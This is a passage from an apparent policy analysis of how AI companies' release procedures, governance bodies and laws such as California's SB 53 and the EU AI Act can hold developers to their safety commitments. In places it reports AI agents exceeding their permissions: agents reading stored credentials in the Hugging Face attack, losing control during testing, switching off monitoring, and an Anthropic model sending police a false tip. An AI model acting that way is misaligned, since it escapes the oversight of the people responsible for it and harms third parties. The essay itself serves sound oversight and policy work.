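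5. Obtain two approvals. The approvers come from reporting lines that meet only at the chief executive, and the release system refuses any model that lacks an approval or whose fingerprint does not match the tested one.

The fingerprint would have prevented the skipped step in the original example, where the product team retrained the model two days before launch. It should also cover the system prompt and the filters, since Grok's troubles began with changes to them. A late fix restarts the procedure, and a four-week delay at $2 million a day costs $56 million. The company will therefore want a shorter route for small fixes, and staff will then be tempted to call large fixes small. Software can certainly block a file that doesn't match the fingerprint. The best precedent for repeating the tests is the Navy's rule that workers must retest any submarine system they open up. However, there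 seems to be no published comparison of AI releases with and without such a block.

Setting the length of testing before choosing the launch date stops managers from shortening step 3. If the model arrives a week late, the specialists still get their full testing time. The launch is delayed by a week, which costs $14 million, and the product team has to explain the delay. GPT-4o, whose launch party invitations went out before testing, shows what can happen when the date is set first. That case is good evidence of the problem but little evidence that the remedy works, since a company could still abandon it when a rival announces a launch.

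Two approvers can still sign without reading the results. Besides timing how long they spend on them, the company could occasionally send approvers a recommendation with a serious planted flaw, which would give them a reason to read every recommendation. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software occasionally shows X-ray screeners images of weapons that are not in the bag. This is cheap, but approvers may resent it, and the company has to make sure that nobody releases a model based on a fake report.

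The product team should also have no control over the pay and promotion of the approvers and the analyst. The evidence for this change is better than for the others, because the Gujarat experiment changed who paid the auditors, though only in combination with other reforms. The company would need a separate career path for the approvers and the analyst. It would also have to keep them close enough to the technical work to argue with the people who do it, which NASA's safety staff could not do before the loss of Columbia.

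### Permissions for agents

AI agents need their own accounts, each linked to the person who assigned the task so that the release system can reject that person's approval of the agent's changes. An agent's account should reach only the systems its task requires and expire when the task ends. It should never be able to approve a change, grant permissions or alter the release block. These controls prevent one engineer from counting as two people, and they would probably have prevented Amazon's December outage.

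Tight permissions make agents less useful because an agent that reaches a locked system has to wait for someone, so staff will ask for broader access. Capable agents may also get past the limits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's governance, reports that the agents in the Hugging Face incident read hundreds of OpenAI's stored credentials. A company should therefore keep the keys to its release system on machines that no agent can reach, and require two people to change the block.

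### Waivers, stops and changes to the rules

Some exceptions are unavoidable. If a live model starts leaking customers' data, the company cannot wait four weeks to release a repair. A waiver for such a case should name the skipped step, the reason and the substitute safeguard, and someone other than the person who requested it should approve it. The waiver should also expire. For example, after three days the release system would return to the last fully tested version unless staff had completed the missing tests.

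Counting waivers shows when they have become routine. If a developer makes 20 releases in a year and waives step 3 for nine of them, either the step is unnecessary for that kind of release or the company has largely stopped doing it, and the board should know which. But counting does little if the people who want to launch also grant the waivers, as they did at NASA. A separate authority like the Navy's requires more staff and causes more delay, but has a much better record.

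The authority to stop a release is useful when something goes wrong between the formal steps. Suppose any tester can halt a release for a day, at a cost of $2 million, and one stop in ten catches a fault with a 1 in 200 chance of causing a $10 billion accident. Ten stops cost $20 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm. But if the company would bear only 10% of that harm, it spends $20 million to save itself $5 million, so its managers have a reason to discourage stops that are worth making.

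Shorter stops reduce this conflict. If each halt ends after four hours unless someone outside the product team extends it, ten halts cost about $3.3 million, and even the company gains from them, leaving aside the time needed to fix the real fault. The evidence is mostly observational, as with aircraft carriers, where junior sailors could stop landings. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is too new to judge.

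A delay before any looser rule takes effect makes it harder for managers to rewrite a threshold that a model has just crossed. The company could set the delay at 60 days, let stricter rules take effect immediately, and keep the old rule for every model already in testing. The delay must also apply to any decision to repeal it. New interpretations would have to count as changes, because managers could otherwise dispute a rule's wording instead of changing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

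Anthropic removed a research threshold two weeks after assessing Claude Opus 4.6. A 60-day delay would have kept the threshold in force until 25 April 2026, giving critics, staff and directors two months to object, but it would not have stopped the change. A delay would also keep a bad rule in force two months longer, although a counted waiver could cover urgent cases. The argument for a delay is sensible, but there is hardly any direct evidence for it.

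### Reporting without punishment

All these controls depend on someone noticing a problem and telling the right people. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators learned that a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

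The FAA set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports. Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or cabin crew member fills in a form describing what went wrong and sends it to NASA. Analysts may phone for details. They then remove anything that could identify the person, and date-stamp the part of the form with the person's name and return it as proof of the report.

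The FAA may not use the reports as evidence for a penalty. If it learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation but will normally waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and they had not committed another in the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still attached.

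The system has received more than two million reports. NASA uses them to send alerts about hazards such as confusing charts and runway markings, publishes a monthly newsletter, and keeps a database that anyone can search. The reports help reveal hazards, but they can't show how often a mistake happens, because filing is voluntary and people are more likely to file when they fear a penalty.

A similar system might have helped OpenAI's early warnings about its agents reach the leaders who handled the response. However, the American system protects people only for inadvertent violations, so a tester who knowingly cuts ten days of work to three to meet a deadline would get no protection. An AI company would also need to protect staff who promptly report a shortcut they took under pressure, but not the manager who ordered it.

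AI companies' channels are closer to ordinary whistleblowing hotlines. In its 2025 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Earlier that year, it had dropped exit agreements under which departing employees who criticised the company could lose shares they had already earned. California now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous channel.

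Anthropic's policy specifies who receives reports and what happens if that person is the problem. OpenAI's covers a wider range of misconduct. But under both policies the company itself receives and investigates reports and decides what other companies may learn from them, so a warning about a shared hazard could easily stay inside the company, as United's did.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

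Both approvers in the redesigned release ultimately answer to the chief executive, who could overrule them. A board can normally dismiss a chief executive, but the dismissal may not last. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees, many of whom stood to gain from a planned share sale, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

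OpenAI has since given a smaller group the narrower power to hold back a model. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an oversight body. The Decoder reported that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns had been addressed. The committee's authority came from a resolution of the nonprofit's board, which could presumably have changed it without anyone else's approval.

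That changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit still controls it and appoints its directors. California's attorney general, who supervises charities in the state, agreed not to object, on terms set out in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract must give it an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. On those matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests.

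The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. The nonprofit must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority. The change does not need the attorney general's approval, but the notice would at least allow time to challenge it.

The committee has used its power. Not For Private Gain quotes Kolter's testimony in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more information had also delayed releases on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. This sworn testimony is the best evidence that such a committee can delay a release at a leading AI developer. But the public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the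 committee had found.

It is also unclear whether the committee can find problems that managers don't bring to it. Its members are part-time directors, and in September Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they had dedicated staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI has not published the contract containing the approval right, or any account of what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack. Not For Private Gain opposed the restructuring, and the private arrangements may be better than the public ones suggest, but OpenAI could easily answer most of these questions.

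Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee that month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify. The agreement required the nonprofit to have a second director who was not on the company's board, and his appointment met that requirement. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of OpenAI. Those nine must consider only the mission when they deal with safety, but they also help run a business that is preparing to sell shares.

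### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic relies on a trust that chooses directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and whose power would grow until they could select most of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its planned public sale of shares, the trust can now elect and remove a majority of the directors. Since a board can normally replace the chief executive, the trust could in principle do so through its directors, but probably not fast enough to stop a release only days away.

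The trust has a more direct role in approving some Risk Reports. There is no public record of the trust or its directors blocking a release, and the company has not said that either ordered the 30 November pause. They may have influenced decisions privately, or managers may never have proposed anything the trust or its directors would have refused.

The seven co-founders will hold most of the remaining power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company they own will receive a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once that company has included fewer than three founders for 90 days,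 whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

This protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases, since they cannot outvote the founders. It does less to guard against the founders' own interests, because each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, however. Anthropic's directors must also balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, whereas OpenAI's are barred from considering shareholders when they decide a safety question.

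The trust's majority is fragile. A pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, reported on 7 October that the trust filled four of the board's seven seats but that one of the four was empty. The remaining directors could therefore split three to three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the casting vote. A trust that is slow to fill a seat can lose its majority without anyone amending a rule. (Those were the terms before the share sale, which may change them.)

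The trust's founding terms also let a large enough majority of shareholders change its powers without the trustees' consent, as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check the details. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the new filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust's members make it look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The four current trustees are a health charity executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

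### Making a rule expensive to undo

Whoever controls a company can usually amend its rules or replace a checker who objects. They can also keep both but provide too few staff to do the work, which attracts less attention. OpenAI's agreement with California has a clause against this, which lets the nonprofit's board decide any disagreement with the company about what resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. The committee could therefore have a strong claim to its own staff, but the clause has no effect unless the nonprofit's directors use it, and most of them also sit on the company's board.

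A company can let outside evaluators publish, which makes it harder to quietly deny them the access they need. In November 2026 OpenAI let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin assessments inside the company. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team of six will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work, so readers may find out if the company withholds records.

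OpenAI still sets most of the terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The company can also decline to renew the pilot after four months.

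A company could give its checkers fixed terms and a budget set several years ahead, and require a board vote and published reasons to dismiss one. Managers could still dismiss a difficult checker, but they would have to do it openly and persuade more people. Together with the delay on rule changes, this might make a rule several times more expensive to undo. In the earlier example, rewriting a rule cost a developer $100 million and obeying it cost $2 billion. If these measures tripled the cost of rewriting the rule to $300 million, the developer would still save $1.7 billion by rewriting it.

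A rule can survive strong commercial pressure only if someone outside the company can refuse changes to it. OpenAI has partly bound itself in this way. It needs the California attorney general's written consent to end its agreement with the state, but it can change the committee's authority after giving notice.

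## Can the law hold a company to its own procedures?

In principle, a law can take away managers' choice about whether to follow a procedure. California requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union also requires them to meet a standard that outsiders wrote. Governments can sue a company that misled the public about its safety, usually under laws much older than AI. All of this is new to AI developers, so it is easier to judge what the rules require than how well they work.

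### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect at the start of 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

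These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, and the review of results before the company releases a model or uses it extensively itself.

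When a law requires a company to "comply with" its own document, a line in that document can become a legal duty. If the hypothetical developer's framework promised to test the safeguards with ten working days of attacks, testing for only three would break state law. But the developer can still change the framework without outside approval. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

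When a large developer releases a new model, or earlier, it must also publish a report that summarises the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no system card for weeks after its launch, and a launch like that would probably be unlawful now. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

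Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone's life is in imminent danger. Most incidents count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke this and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. According to the state, the Hugging Face attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

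The Act gives special protection to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. They can report a breach of the Act, or a substantial danger to the public, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If a protected employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell directors about the reports every quarter, except any director whom a report accuses. A product engineer who notices that colleagues have shortened a test is probably outside this group and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

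### What a million-dollar fine can deter

A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

The hypothetical developer gained $28 million by skipping its safeguard tests and releasing a model two weeks early. Even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, it would be $27 million ahead, not counting the cost of any accident. If the chance of paying were one in ten, the expected fine would be $100,000. The Act doesn't specify how to count violations, but a court would have to find more than 28, and impose the maximum fine for each, to leave the developer worse off.

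Beyond the fine, a court's finding that a developer broke a safety law could frighten customers and investors, and plaintiffs might use it in other lawsuits. These effects may matter a good deal to a company that is about to sell shares, but they are hard to predict, and a manager facing a launch date may well ignore them.

New York's RAISE Act was originally much stricter. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended Act drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

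The main duties in New York's amended Act resemble California's, but New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days. The Act also creates an office to oversee developers within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. A specialist office could make the law more effective by finding more breaches, even though the fines are small. The Act does not take effect until January 2027, so there is no record of enforcement to compare with California's.

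Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, defends this approach, arguing that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason to let companies choose their tests, but it doesn't justify a fine so low that companies can profit by ignoring the tests.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: hacking, mass-casualty weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each kind, OpenAI would put the model in one of three risk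 tiers, which determined the safeguards the model needed.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework. But the Midas Project says this framework has no assessment for loss of control, which the Hugging Face attack had just brought to public attention.

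OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. That is a reasonable account of how the documents relate, but it doesn't explain why the promised tiers are missing. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, or it may never have assigned them, which would be a more serious departure from the framework. Outsiders cannot tell which happened.

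The maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation, or $12 million if it counted each missing tier as one.

There seems to be no official finding on the allegation. California served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and to wider monitoring of whether AI companies obey California law. The monitoring could include the missing tiers, but the announcement's summary does not mention them.

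The Midas Project could make its case because anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept its promise by reading a public document. A shortened test would be much harder to detect. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the Act supports this objection, since it doesn't assign any agency to inspect developers or repeat their tests.

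### Europe's outside standard

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them with up-to-date methods (including deliberate attacks), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

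These duties are broad, so independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet them. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they are obeying the Act. Companies that don't sign must show this another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed after the code appeared in July 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a company writes a safety framework, follows it, and sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model explaining why its risk is acceptable. It normally also has to use independent evaluators. If its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it should tell the AI Office within five days.

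In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million. The $28 million shortcut would then be unprofitable if the chance of paying the full fine were above about 5%, though the Commission may impose much smaller fines in practice.

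The EU's standard still leaves a lot to the company. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, but must justify those decisions to the AI Office. An official may struggle to challenge them if a risk has no agreed limit. The Act also generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not have covered the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

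### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI and the nonprofit that controls it. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain them. It attributes these failures to a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company obstructed the state's investigation.

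Some of these allegations may be hard to prove. To show that OpenAI broke an internal policy, the state will need the policy's wording at the time and evidence of what staff did. OpenAI's later descriptions of its monitoring do not establish either. For the claim about culture, the state will need different evidence, such as messages showing that managers kept a test running to meet a deadline.

The lawsuit relies on two older bodies of law. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments. This claim could succeed even if no statute required those precautions, because OpenAI said it was taking them.

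The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a community. This claim does not depend on a promise, so a company could not avoid it by staying silent about safety. But courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes, while in 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of opioids. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed particular organisations rather than the public. Bonta is likely to reply that the same failures endanger critical infrastructure.

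The state wants civil penalties, a court order to change OpenAI's practices, and for the company to give up any profits from the conduct, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law can reach $2,500 per violation, and a court could count each customer as a separate violation. A million misled customers could then mean a maximum of $2.5 billion. Judges have wide discretion over the count and the amount, so this figure is only a theoretical limit.

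Taking back profits would not by itself deter shortcuts. If a developer gains $28 million by skipping the tests and has a one in ten chance of having to return it, it still comes out $25.2 million ahead on average.

A court order could do more to make a procedure binding. If a judge ordered OpenAI to follow its own 30-minute rule for severe alerts, managers could no longer drop the rule without asking the judge, and ignoring it could put the company in contempt of court. The settlement with Ranbaxy worked similarly, although inspectors were still reporting problems there months later.

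OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and promised to keep working with the attorney general. OpenAI's rivals have had similar incidents. That may affect what counts as reasonable care, but it doesn't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

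The case is at a very early stage. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published a week after the filing, reports comments from Bonta's newsletter but no further step in court.

That month four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asks for court orders to change the companies' conduct. The groups may have trouble getting the case heard because private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, must normally show that they lost money or property.

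### The incentive to write vague rules

Any law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. If one developer promises ten working days of safeguard testing in its framework, another promises "appropriate" testing, and both test for three days, the first has broken SB 53 and the second probably hasn't, though their customers face the same risk. A cautious lawyer would advise the first developer to adopt the second's vaguer wording.

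The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If OpenAI had chosen a vaguer rule, such as a promise to "consider relevant risks", the Midas Project could not have alleged that tiers were missing.

Lawsuits over misleading statements also give companies a reason to publish less. A company that says little about its monitoring is harder to accuse of deception, because a plaintiff has fewer statements to quote.

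There is not yet good evidence that companies have responded in this way. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but Holden Karnofsky says he was already pushing for the change seven months before the governor signed the Act. OpenAI's May 2026 framework was quite specific, even though the law was already in force.

The small fine may be one reason. A developer that could lose at most $1 million has little to gain from weakening its framework, and a specific framework may reassure customers. A fine large enough to outweigh $28 million would make existing promises more binding, but it would also give developers more reason to make vague ones. Legislators who raise the fine should also set a minimum for what developers must promise in their frameworks.

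A law could set that minimum without dictating every test. It could require the framework to specify who runs each test, on which version of the model, for how long, and who can stop the release. A regulator could reject a framework that leaves these out. SB 53 already requires frameworks to cover ten subjects, but a company can cover a subject without committing to much. The EU code guards against this better because officials can question a vague framework before anything has gone wrong.

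Lower penalties for companies that report their own breaches would also help. A developer that found a test had been shortened, told the regulator within days and reran the test in full might pay a tenth of the usual fine. Developers would then have less reason to write rules too vague to break. The discount should not apply when managers planned the breach. Otherwise, they could shorten the test, report it after the launch and keep most of the gain.

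### Proposals to strengthen the law

The most detailed guidance on carrying out SB 53 is a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) and a group led by Scott Singer describe the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. The report counts the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices that will shape the law for years. It urges California to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it hears about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research.

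Verification would address the main weakness of SB 53, but ARI's criticism suggests that this half of the bargain hardly exists yet. Having more evaluators will not help much if a company can refuse to let them in. They would need a right of access to the models and, as the Ranbaxy case showed, to the original test records. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome: one writer to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser to OpenAI. Companies and officials may both prefer a system based on cooperation, though these moves don't make the recommendations wrong.

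In August 2026, OpenAI also asked for a stricter law, proposing that SB 53 cover models still in training or evaluation, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Developers would have to monitor these models for potential serious incidents and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had once opposed the law, and was the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to it.

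The proposal would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, but little else. OpenAI defines a serious incident as conduct that could both bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. An agent that switched off OpenAI's own monitoring would not meet that definition, and neither, probably, would one that sent the police a false tip, as an Anthropic model did in Philadelphia. The proposal, as Constantin describes it, also would not change the $1 million fine. Rivals might suspect OpenAI of asking for rules that would cost them more than they cost OpenAI, which has already built much of the monitoring, but that would not be a reason to reject a useful rule.

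Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks California should have adopted his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits. For a first violation that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, it would have allowed a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. If that cost was $500 million, the maximum fine would have been $50 million, which would outweigh the two-week gain if the developer were likely to pay it. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, *California's SB 53*. The events of 2026 provide some of that evidence, but they do not show that SB 1047's rules would have worked.

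Congress could replace much of this with a national law. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers of the most advanced models to join a federal testing programme before release. A developer that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. After 28 days on sale, the fine would match the hypothetical developer's gain, and it would keep rising. However, the programme could delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and officials could demand a model's underlying files, which would give thieves another place to steal them from.

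A broader AI bill, which OpenAI and Anthropic support, has not passed (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Their support may help it pass, but it could also mean they expect its duties to burden them little. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in January, and supporters would then have to reintroduce them.

A national law would stop developers from choosing the most lenient state and could reach companies that California cannot easily sue. But SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal Act that required companies to publish a framework without requiring them to follow it could remove California's new duty to follow one.
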